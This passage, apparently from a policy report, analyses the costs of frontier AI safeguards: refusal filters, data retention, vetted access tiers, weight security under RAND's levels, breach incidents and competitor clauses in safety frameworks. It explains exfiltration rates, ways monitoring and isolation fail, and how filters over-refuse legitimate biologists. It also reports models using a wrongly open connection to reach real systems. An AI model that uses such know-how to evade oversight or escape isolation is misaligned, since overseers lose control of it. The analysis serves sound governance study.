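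Anthropic used a broad biology filter because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months, and a month's delay is expensive in this industry. The broad filter let the company sell the model to programmers and bankers while it worked on a narrower one. This spared most customers a delay but gave biologists a worse product, which may well have been the least harmful option overall. Because a company can use a crude filter to avoid a late launch, a high refusal rate doesn't necessarily show that it has put safety before sales.

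Over the following weeks, staff rewrote the biology rules with advice from internal and outside experts and retrained the classifier. On 7 August Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology interventions in its tests. Patients could now ask about lab results, and students could ask about cells. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that professionals still could not use Fable for biology research or drug development.

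Under what Anthropic calls a fallback, a customer whose request is blocked gets an answer from one of the company's less capable Opus models instead of a flat refusal. If that answer is good enough to cut the cost of a wrong intervention from $1 to 10 cents, each extra harmful request caught in the earlier example costs $300 instead of $3,000. The developer can then reasonably choose a lower cut-off.

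The fallback still lowers performance, and Anthropic's own test results give a rough idea of how much. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a score of 55.8% for Fable on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser filters for vetted users, scored 60.9%, though some of the difference may be chance. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Fable scored zero on every task that triggered the filters.

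Security professionals have had a similar experience to biologists. For example, commercial models refused to read attack records for Hugging Face's investigators. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1. The classifier had become more precise, and Anthropic had also changed the rules to let people use Fable to find flaws in software, though not to write code that exploits them. The 60% figure does not separate these two effects, which matters because a looser rule helps some attackers as well as defenders, while a more precise classifier does not. Requests for penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, still go to an Opus model.

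AI researchers were angriest about a filter that limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, at first without notifying users. Anthropic estimated that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). After a backlash, it apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the filters. Researchers had good reason to object, because someone who gets a poor answer without a warning may blame their own idea and drop it.

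### Keeping customers' data

A filter that checks one exchange at a time cannot connect requests spread over several accounts and weeks, as the more sophisticated attacks often are. To find those patterns, a developer has to keep customers' data for a while. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) required the company, from 9 June, to store every request to its Mythos-class models, including Fable, and every answer from them for 30 days. By default, none of its staff could read this data. A small group of approved reviewers could look at a conversation if, for example, the automated system flagged it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Anthropic said it would not train on the data.

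The rule made no noticeable difference to ordinary subscribers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. But Forrester pointed out that it overrode the "zero data retention" agreements some businesses had. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the trouble this caused them. When a new vendor starts holding a company's data, the company may have to notify all its customers and update its contracts. Banks, law firms and drug companies also have strict rules about who may see privileged documents, inside information or safety reports.

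In a report quoted in Metz's Bloomberg article *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic wrote that retention would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". It later listed the policy among its risk factors, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, and Mowshowitz found the passage on page 49 of the prospectus.

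It is hard to tell how many sales Anthropic lost because of the policy. Yeni Şafak reports that the company's quarterly growth fell from 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third. In thezvi, Mowshowitz lists data retention as one cause, but he also blames several unpopular Opus models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and mentions claims that business is always slower in the third quarter. Losing even 1% of that quarter's revenue would have meant losing $168 million, probably more than filters like the probe system cost to run.

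Competitors did not follow. OpenAI offered eligible customers zero data retention in August, Engadget reports, and The Stack adds that the policy let customers keep the data on their own systems. In September Anthropic announced a similar arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and began rolling out an early version in late November. Customers still keep their data for 30 days, but in their own cloud accounts and under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans it for signs of serious misuse. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage, a cost that Jon Turow, who runs safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz would be "immaterial".

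Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. For the several months before the system was ready, it let eligible customers use Fable with no data retention, which meant giving up monitoring that it had called necessary in June. The classifiers do not need stored data, so they still covered these customers, and a large bank is unlikely to build a weapon. But thieves had already used stolen business credentials to misuse models, and Anthropic says such cases are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

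The finished system also shifts some of the work of handling misuse to the customer. When a scan finds something suspicious, the customer gets the details and decides what to do. Anthropic gets an alert but cannot see the conversations. This should work well against an outsider with a stolen password, because the customer badly wants to know, but less well when the culprit is an employee and the customer would prefer to avoid a scandal. A campaign that runs across several companies may also be harder to spot when each holds its own records.

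OpenAI is testing private inference, which would hide customers' requests and answers from OpenAI even while its systems process them. If customers come to expect that level of privacy, any developer that wants people to investigate suspicious use will have a harder time persuading them to accept this.

### One model at two levels of access

Retention annoyed customers with sensitive data, whereas filters mostly annoy customers whose work resembles an attack. Anthropic checks the identity of customers in the second group and relaxes the filters for those who pass. They get Mythos instead of Fable.

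When the fifth generation came out in June, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to the US government, to approved biology researchers and to its partners in Project Glasswing, through which companies test its strongest models on their own systems. By the release of version 5.1, it had two programmes for professionals. The Cyber Verification Program offered people who defend computer systems Opus and Sonnet models with looser cybersecurity filters, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos later. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, gives biologists a version of Mythos with filters suited to professional research and all its other safeguards still on. Security teams can now apply for Mythos 5.2 too, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

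The worked example shows why this is attractive. Suppose 90% of the 50,000 people wrongly refused under the cautious cut-off are security and biology professionals, and the developer vets all of them and lifts the filter on their work. Wrong refusals fall to about 5,000, the same as under the permissive cut-off, but the filter still catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests instead of 80, provided no attackers get through the vetting.

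Some attackers will pass the vetting. If they send 10 of the 100 harmful requests, the filter catches about 86, which is still better than giving everyone the permissive cut-off. The advantage disappears only when they send about 16. The calculation favours vetting, but it treats every harmful request as equally bad. Someone who can build a convincing professional identity or steal a real laboratory's account is probably more capable than the average person the filter stops. Vetting therefore has to keep out a few very determined people, and the developer has to monitor the accounts it has approved, which is another reason to keep data.

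Two levels of access let Anthropic keep specialists as customers without giving the public the same abilities. They also helped it reach the mass market, because it judged the strict version safe enough to sell widely. Forrester notes that Fable 5 cost less than half as much per token as the earlier Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could now make its money on volume. Anthropic also earns some money from the restricted abilities through a narrower product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1. It scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for a person to review, without giving the customer unrestricted use of the model.

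In February 2026 OpenAI started a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, which places fewer restrictions on people who do defensive security work once they verify their identity. It also has a version of GPT-6 for this work, GPT-6 Cyber, which Anthropic lists next to Mythos 5.2 in a table of cybersecurity scores. The two scores (61% and 76.3%) are not comparable, because each company ran its own set of tasks.

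Identity checks take up the developer's staff time, and applicants must spend time and give up some privacy. The checks also favour people with an employer to vouch for them over students and independent researchers, who find many of the flaws in widely used software. Access can also depend on nationality. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only a set of American organisations could use it, though Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit others. A defender who can't get access can use Opus instead or run an open-weight model, as Hugging Face's investigators did.

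## What protecting model weights costs

Filters and identity checks stop working once someone copies a model's weights to a machine outside the developer's control. Weight security therefore protects a company's spending on its other safeguards. It costs a modest amount by industry standards, but it can slow research considerably.

### What a thief gets

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief would avoid the cost of training it and could run it on a dozen or so high-end AI chips, which a criminal group could rent and a state would already own.

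When a filter fails, one attacker usually gets some dangerous answers, and the developer can improve the filter the next day. If someone steals the model weights, the developer cannot update the stolen copy or see what people do with it, and the thief can sell or publish it.

A stolen model loses value over time. If open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimates, a criminal could get similar abilities by waiting. That is a fair argument against very expensive protection for an ordinary model. It is weaker for a model that can break into well-defended systems, because four months is long enough to attack many of them before their owners fix the flaws. A state could also use the stolen model to help build a successor.

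### RAND's five levels

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set out five security levels based on the strength of the attackers a company can probably stop. The researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

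| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack | Typical protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Passwords and regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Stronger login checks and encrypted storage |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Weights on a few controlled systems, few people with access, checks on insiders |
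| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Encryption while the model runs, tight limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Fully isolated networks and purpose-built hardware |

The dollar figures are the attacker's budget, and the cost of defence is much harder to estimate. Nevo and colleagues judged that no company could reach SL5 in 2024, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Designing secure hardware and installing it across data centres usually takes years, however much a company spends.

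The scale is also based on human attackers. If AI agents let an attacker do for $1 million what cost $10 million in 2024, a company that doesn't change its defences could drop a level.

Leading developers seem to be near the middle of the scale. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Thiergart said that some weights were still on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though this was likely to become rarer. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. The Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not confirm the report. If the report is right, a state agency that seriously tried to steal the weights would have a good chance of succeeding.

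### How security slows research

Researchers at a frontier developer work with the weights all day, repeatedly loading them, altering them and examining what happens inside the model. Each barrier that protects the weights from theft therefore also hinders their work.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes protections that the company first applied to Claude Opus 4. A second person has to approve access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved programs. A researcher who wants to try a new tool may therefore have to wait for it to be approved.

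Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the file is so large, the limit makes it slow to steal. Copying the two-terabyte model would take a thief about 33 minutes at one gigabyte a second, but 23 days at one megabyte a second, which would give the security team time to notice.

Limiting outbound data works less well on computers that answer customers, because they have to send out a lot of text. A system that writes a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends four megabytes a second. A thief who managed to disguise the weights as answers could steal them in less than six days, or sooner by compressing the file. Developers can set much lower limits on research clusters, but researchers also need to move datasets, results and trial versions of models between clusters.

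When a cluster is isolated from the internet, staff have to bring in each piece of outside software, and someone has to check it. Isolation can also fail through a simple mistake. An outside testing partner left on an internet connection that should have been off, and Anthropic's models used it to reach real systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026).

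Vetting staff slows hiring and catches only some insider threats. Federal and California law prohibit OpenAI from refusing to hire people because of their nationality (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too*, 2024). Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, acknowledged that hiring widely brought risks, but said, "We need the best and brightest minds working on this technology."

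Companies mind these delays so much because they can erode a lead over rivals, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, each costing $1 million a year, and security takes up 10% of their time. The lost time costs $100 million a year, which a frontier developer can easily afford. But if research also slows by 10%, the company loses 1.2 months of progress each year, and a three-month lead over a rival with looser security rules would be gone in two and a half years. With a 20% slowdown, the lead would be gone in 15 months.

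Rules that restrict access to model weights have almost no effect on salespeople, who never work with the weights. They most hinder the researchers building the next model, whose speed the company relies on to compete. Those researchers can also leave for a rival that gives them more access, so a developer may hesitate to impose such rules even when it has the money for them.

The 10% figure could be too high. Researchers often wait for computing power, and an access check adds little delay if the chips are busy anyway. Good design also helps, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* argues that data centres for frontier AI need security standards "productivity-optimised" for this kind of work. AI agents can also work inside an isolated cluster and handle some of the paperwork. But giving an agent access to the weights creates another possible way to steal them. When Anthropic tightened access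 in August 2026, it reduced the number of automated accounts, as well as people, that could reach the weights, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

Anthropic also assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. At $1 million each, they would cost $150 million a year, less than 1% of the company's revenue in the third quarter alone. What they would otherwise have built is probably worth more than their pay.

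### The insider change of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, its first model released under the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy then required these protections for a model that might significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable, but it could not rule it out, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution.

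Eight days earlier, Anthropic had made the security half of the ASL-3 standard easier to meet. The old text required the company to protect model weights from all insiders except highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised, such as an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service. The new text excluded all "sophisticated insiders", according to Anthropic's log of policy changes. The policy defined these broadly, as people who had access to systems that process the weights or could request it. ASL-3 security still had to stop criminal hackers and employees outside that group.

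Anthropic called this a minor revision. It reasoned that the danger the standard addressed came from amateurs seeking help with a weapon, and that stolen weights were only a small part of that danger. It also considered the risk from automated AI research minimal at the time. The reasoning about amateurs is partly sound, since an amateur is unlikely to recruit an Anthropic engineer. But an insider could steal the weights for money or out of anger and publish them, and an amateur could then download them.

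Critics objected that the excluded group might include a large share of Anthropic's technical staff. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a standard that does not have to stop the employee may not stop a criminal using the employee's password. The critics also thought the weaker standard was far too low for models that could speed up AI research, since states would want to steal those models. They conceded that other companies had promised less.

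The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic may have been breaking its own rule until it changed the text, because the policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could no longer rule out that a model needed it. No public evidence settles this. Anthropic might simply have noticed that the requirement was badly worded shortly before first using it. Still, it could have kept the old requirement, admitted that it fell short and said when it would comply. It had been open about smaller lapses the year before.

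Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are different standards despite their similar names. SL3 covers threats from insiders, so after the change a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

### The Cathedral intrusion

Anthropic has a programme that pays outside researchers who find flaws in its systems. In early October 2026, a startup called Cathedral reported through the programme that it had broken into those systems. Former staff of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, had founded Cathedral months earlier.

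Cathedral's researchers spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. They then used AI agents to attack the outside business software that Anthropic uses for sales and administration, and the agents gained access within 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages. Some of those messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia, citing a Washington Post report.

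Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had gained access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, and to contact details for some customers and partners. It said the researchers did not get model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws.

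The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Neither is neutral, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time and Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to the US government. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

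The intrusion shows that a small company with AI agents could get into the business systems of a frontier developer. It is much weaker evidence about the security of the weights, which Anthropic keeps elsewhere. The failed attack on Anthropic's own software is slightly reassuring, but a few days of work is far less than the several months that RAND's SL3 attackers would have.

Stolen messages can do damage even when the weights are safe. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the methods and design knowledge that make models better. This knowledge is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's heads. A researcher can give some of it away in a short conversation. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of how the company designed its technology, but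 did not reach the systems where it builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. It did not tell the FBI either. Its executives believed the hacker was a private individual, so they saw no threat to national security.

### The arrest at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, specialists searching an OpenAI conference room for surveillance equipment found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer nine days later. The engineer planned to hide more devices around the building, according to the criminal complaint, as reported in The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The Chinese outlet Ifeng reported in November that OpenAI had fired the engineer, who has pleaded not guilty.

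OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. A recorder in a meeting room would pick up conversations about research and strategy, but it could not copy two terabytes of weights. If the allegations are true, the case shows that a determined insider can pass a frontier developer's hiring checks. It also suggests that searching rooms is worthwhile, since OpenAI says the recorder had been there for only a few days.

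To avoid disrupting the investigation, OpenAI reduced the engineer's access to its systems and offices in stages and coordinated the dismissal with the FBI, according to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026). A company that suspects an insider may therefore have to leave that person some access for a while, which is safer if few employees can reach the weights.

### Restricted clusters and 18,000 fixes

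In November 2026, Anthropic announced security measures along with a delay to its next training run. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company now trains and runs its most sensitive models on highly restricted computing clusters, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its methods. Anthropic is also using Claude to help write replacements for some outside software.

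The replacements could block the kind of route Cathedral used. But new software has flaws too, and it lacks the many customers who look for flaws in a widely used product. The restricted clusters protect the weights more directly. Anthropic has not said how many people can use them, how fast data can leave them or whether outsiders have tried to break in, so they are hard to place on RAND's scale.

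Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei wrote that these were "representative of what AI-driven vulnerability discovery is finding across the industry", in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, whose author had heard of higher numbers at other companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) separately counts 5,087 flaws that Anthropic has found in other people's open-source projects, which had confirmed fixes for only 629. Repairs evidently go much faster when a company controls the software.

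The 18,000 fixes are evidence that Anthropic is putting real effort into security, but they don't measure how secure the weights are. Many of the issues may have been trivial, and a single remaining flaw could be enough for a thief. The results of a second, independent search would be more useful. If it found 1,000 issues and 900 were already among the 18,000, the systems probably had about 20,000 in total, with 2,000 still to fix. If only 500 were already known, the total would be nearer 36,000. This method assumes that the two searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. The subtle flaws that a state would look for are harder to find, so the method would tend to undercount them.

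### How other dangerous industries enforce security

Companies in other industries also used to decide for themselves how much to spend on security. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It also draws on a review of earlier research and interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

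The bodies that set up these systems did so because they believed market forces would not produce enough security. Mitch and colleagues found that such a system needs a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties or lost benefits for companies that don't comply. When one of these is weak, fewer companies comply and more gaps appear. AI companies' voluntary promises are weakest on checks and penalties. The insider change showed this, because Anthropic wrote the standard, changed it and judged whether it had met it.

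Mitch and colleagues then compared four approaches for frontier AI:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law with security standards, inspections and penalties | High | High | High |
| Approval for companies that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
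| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, since no country has tried all four approaches. The researchers argue that a law with strict standards may be justified if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and that a lighter approach makes more sense if the danger is smaller.

If a law slowed every American developer by the same 10% as in the earlier example, none would lose its lead over the others. Foreign developers not covered by the law would still gain on them. But weak security also helps those developers, who can catch up by stealing a model.

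### Whether one company could reach SL4 or SL5

Some people in the industry argue that no company can reach the top security levels without government help. The argument is strong for SL5. A company at that level would have to stop attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, and it cannot test its defences against techniques it has never heard of. The few organisations that know those techniques are mostly intelligence agencies. They may also know which companies a foreign state is targeting, and they can investigate job applicants in ways an employer cannot. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to government vetting and to government teams that test defences by attacking them.

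Even with that help, nobody could be certain of success. The SL5 standard describes only a level of security that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states.

The case that a company cannot reach the required security by itself is weaker for SL4, which Anthropic now recommends for the whole industry instead of promising to reach it alone. SL4 is meant to withstand attackers with about $10 million and a year, whereas Anthropic held $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026. A company can implement many of the protections itself, such as isolating clusters, reducing access and limiting outgoing data. Governments could still help a great deal with vetting staff, because a hostile state can place its own people inside a company. But the main obstacle is probably that a company would lose research speed while its competitors kept theirs. That is a good argument for a rule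 that binds every company, but it does little to show that SL4 is impossible.

A developer could also give the strongest protection only to its most dangerous models. If 100 of its 1,000 researchers worked on those models and lost 30% of their time to security, the company would lose 3% of its research time. Anthropic is taking roughly this approach with its restricted clusters. It works best for a model that stays in the laboratory. Serving a popular model to millions of customers usually means putting copies of the weights in many data centres, some owned by other companies, and a thief needs to get into only one.

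## How commitments are revised and tied to competitors

A company that slows its research to protect model weights can lose ground to a rival that doesn't. Several developers' safety frameworks therefore include clauses that let them relax or skip a protection if a rival has a comparable model without it. These clauses apply exactly when a promise becomes hard to keep, so a promise with a loose clause offers little assurance.

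Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the clauses in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and at least six compared their own risks with those of competitors' models, openly or by implication.

### What the clauses allow

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. If another frontier developer builds or releases a model with a High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that capability. It must first "rigorously confirm" the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to show that they are. The clause dates from April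 2025 and belongs to the framework that OpenAI began rewriting in August 2026.

Google DeepMind's clause says the company may adjust its recommended security level for model weights if its model is not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security. The February 2025 version went further and made the company's adoption of its protocols depend partly on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind removed that line in September 2025.

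Meta doesn't need a separate clause about competitors, because a Meta model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. A rival's release could therefore bring a Meta model below the threshold without any change to the model or to Meta's rules. Microsoft and Amazon also compare their models with tools that are already available, and Microsoft mentions open-weight models.

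Anthropic had a clause much like OpenAI's until February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead allows the company to go ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high, if it explains how its models compare with competitors' and why it should continue.

| Developer and date of text | Trigger | Evidence the company needs | Duty to announce |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation, and a judgement that overall risk will not meaningfully rise | Yes, with information showing that its safeguards are still stronger |
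| Anthropic, July 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on adding little to it | An analysis of competitors' abilities and protections | Yes, in a Risk Report, which it may redact |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with similar abilities have weaker security | Not specified | Not specified |
| Meta, February 2025 | The catastrophe could happen without this model | Not specified | Not specified |

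None of the four requires an outsider to confirm the facts about the rival before the company acts on them.

### The marginal-risk argument

These clauses are based on marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a model and the risk without it. That difference depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of novices could complete a dangerous biology task without AI, 20% could with a rival's existing model, and 22% could with a new model. The new model adds 17 percentage points compared with no AI, but only 2 compared with the rival's.

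Some thresholds compare a model with a fixed baseline, so a rival's release cannot make the model look safer. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. The baseline in the competitor clauses changes with rivals' models, so a company that finds its own model dangerous can then relax its protections because a competitor's model is dangerous too.

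The argument for tying commitments to what competitors do is quite strong in some cases. If a terrorist can get the same instructions from an unprotected model, a filter on a second model does little to prevent the attack but still blocks vaccine researchers. Switching models can be easy, as Hugging Face's investigators found when commercial models refused to help them.

A protection can also put the company that adopts it at a disadvantage. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and a rival without such monitoring could use that capacity to train its next model. Williams and colleagues note that none of the frameworks openly gives competitive disadvantage as a reason for its clause, but think companies may be considering it.

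Regulators in other fields also compare risks. European transport rules require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. In biology, one more laboratory working with a virus that several others already hold may add little risk, though such laboratories work under strict oversight. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline lower its standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

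### Where the argument can fail

To use such a clause properly, a company has to know what the rival's model can do, how well the rival has protected it, and how much relaxing its own protections would change total risk, all of which are hard to find out. Anthropic could not tell whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it knows far less about OpenAI's models. A rival's public test scores may overstate its model's abilities, and the rival may keep some of its safeguards secret. Developers have sometimes collaborated on evaluations, which helps, but a company that wants to save money has a reason to overestimate a rival's model and underestimate its safeguards.

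For misuse, the argument also assumes that attackers know about the unprotected model and can easily switch to it, but many may know only the famous one. If 40 of every 100 would-be attackers would give up when a well-known model refused, removing its filter would help those 40, even though a less protected model was already available. Attackers may also get further by using two models with different strengths than by using either alone.

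The argument is weakest for harm that grows with the number of users. Suppose a careless company has 50 million users, and each year its model gives one in a million of them medical advice that seriously hurts them. A careful company has 200 million users and hurts one in ten million. The careless company hurts 50 people a year and the careful one hurts 20, for a total of 70. If the careful company relaxes its safeguards to match its rival's, it hurts 200 of its own users a year, and the total rises to 250.

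The risk of losing control adds up in a similar way. If one badly protected model has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2%. Escaped models might also make each other more dangerous.

A company that relaxes a protection may also increase its legal liability, because it would struggle to call a danger unforeseeable after guarding against it. Arguing that someone else would have caused the harm anyway is not always a defence either. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a miner who gets cancer after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could truthfully argue that its own precautions would not have saved him, but some courts would hold all five liable.

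### Five small increases

Small increases can add up even if every company measures risk perfectly. Suppose that five developers each accept a 10% increase in the total risk, on the grounds that 10% is small. Each takes the existing level as its baseline, including whatever the others have already added. If the risk starts at 100, it goes to 110, 121, 133, 146 and finally 161:

1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.61

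The total has risen by 61%, though no company accepted an increase of more than 10%. If they had all measured their 10% against the original level, the total would have risen by 50%, so the moving baseline accounts for the other 11 percentage points. If each company does this once more with its next model, the total will reach 259% of its original level.

To keep the total increase to 10%, each of the five could add only about 1.9%. They would need to agree on a starting level and on how to divide the increase, and someone would have to track the total. None of the clauses provides for this. OpenAI's clause refers to a "meaningful" increase and Anthropic's old clause to a "small" one, but neither gives a number.

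The example fits dangers that grow with each additional model, such as loss of control. If attackers all used whichever model was weakest, relaxing the protections on a second one would add very little danger. Williams and colleagues describe a different problem for that case, in which one careless company triggers a sudden drop in everyone's protections. OpenAI's promise to stay above the rival would limit the drop but not prevent it. If protection were scored from 0 to 100, a company at 90 whose rival was at 20 could drop to 21 and still keep that part of its promise. It would then have to rely on its own judgement that the overall risk had not meaningfully risen.

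### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more capable models. The system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety work fell behind, according to the original text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

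Under a narrow exception, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. Even then, the company would act only in consultation with governments.

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception in a footnote. Anthropic could now lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. GovAI points out that this made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle. Most readers would not have learned this from the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which still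 described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections.

The 2024 revision also loosened other requirements. In the first version, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own would have needed stronger protections. The revision required only more testing, because Anthropic no longer thought the ability dangerous enough at that level. The company also dropped a promise to protect its less capable models from distillation. But it added more internal criticism of its safety assessments and a threshold for models that could speed up AI research.

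### The dispute over ASL-4

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also promised that by the time it had a model that needed ASL-3 protections, it would have defined the next level, ASL-4. If it kept this promise, it would decide what protections a very dangerous model needed before it had one.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, critics objected that it had not kept its promise to define the next set of tests. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, the company had dropped that promise on 31 March, seven weeks before the release. It explained that its thresholds did not fall naturally into levels, so defining the next set of tests each time would add "unnecessary complexity". It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger protections.

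Anthropic has a partial defence, because its March revision specified which abilities would require protections beyond ASL-3. The company had therefore identified some of the dangers it would need to prepare for, but it had not described those protections in any detail. When it announced its new policy in February 2026, it still described the higher levels as "largely undefined".

Anthropic either broke the promise or withdrew it in time, depending on which date matters. The old rule applied when the company developed an ASL-3 model, and it was probably already developing Opus 4 by the end of March. In either case, Anthropic withdrew the promise just before keeping it would have required real work.

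### Version 3.0

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI, Anthropic previously started with demanding protections that it could lower if competitors did not keep up, whereas it now starts with more modest protections that it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic will keep its existing ASL-3 protections on its own, but security around RAND's SL4 is now only a recommendation to the whole industry. The policy drops the implied promise to pause. It also drops the "affirmative case", a written argument that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of misaligned models, which was required once models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Radiological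 and nuclear weapons are also left out, without an explanation.

Anthropic added two kinds of public document, Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. In a Risk Report, it has to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk rivals' models already pose. It also has to report where it has departed from the protections in its previous report. GovAI noted that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way.

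Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals, some with dates. The company calls them public goals rather than "hard commitments" and says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it.

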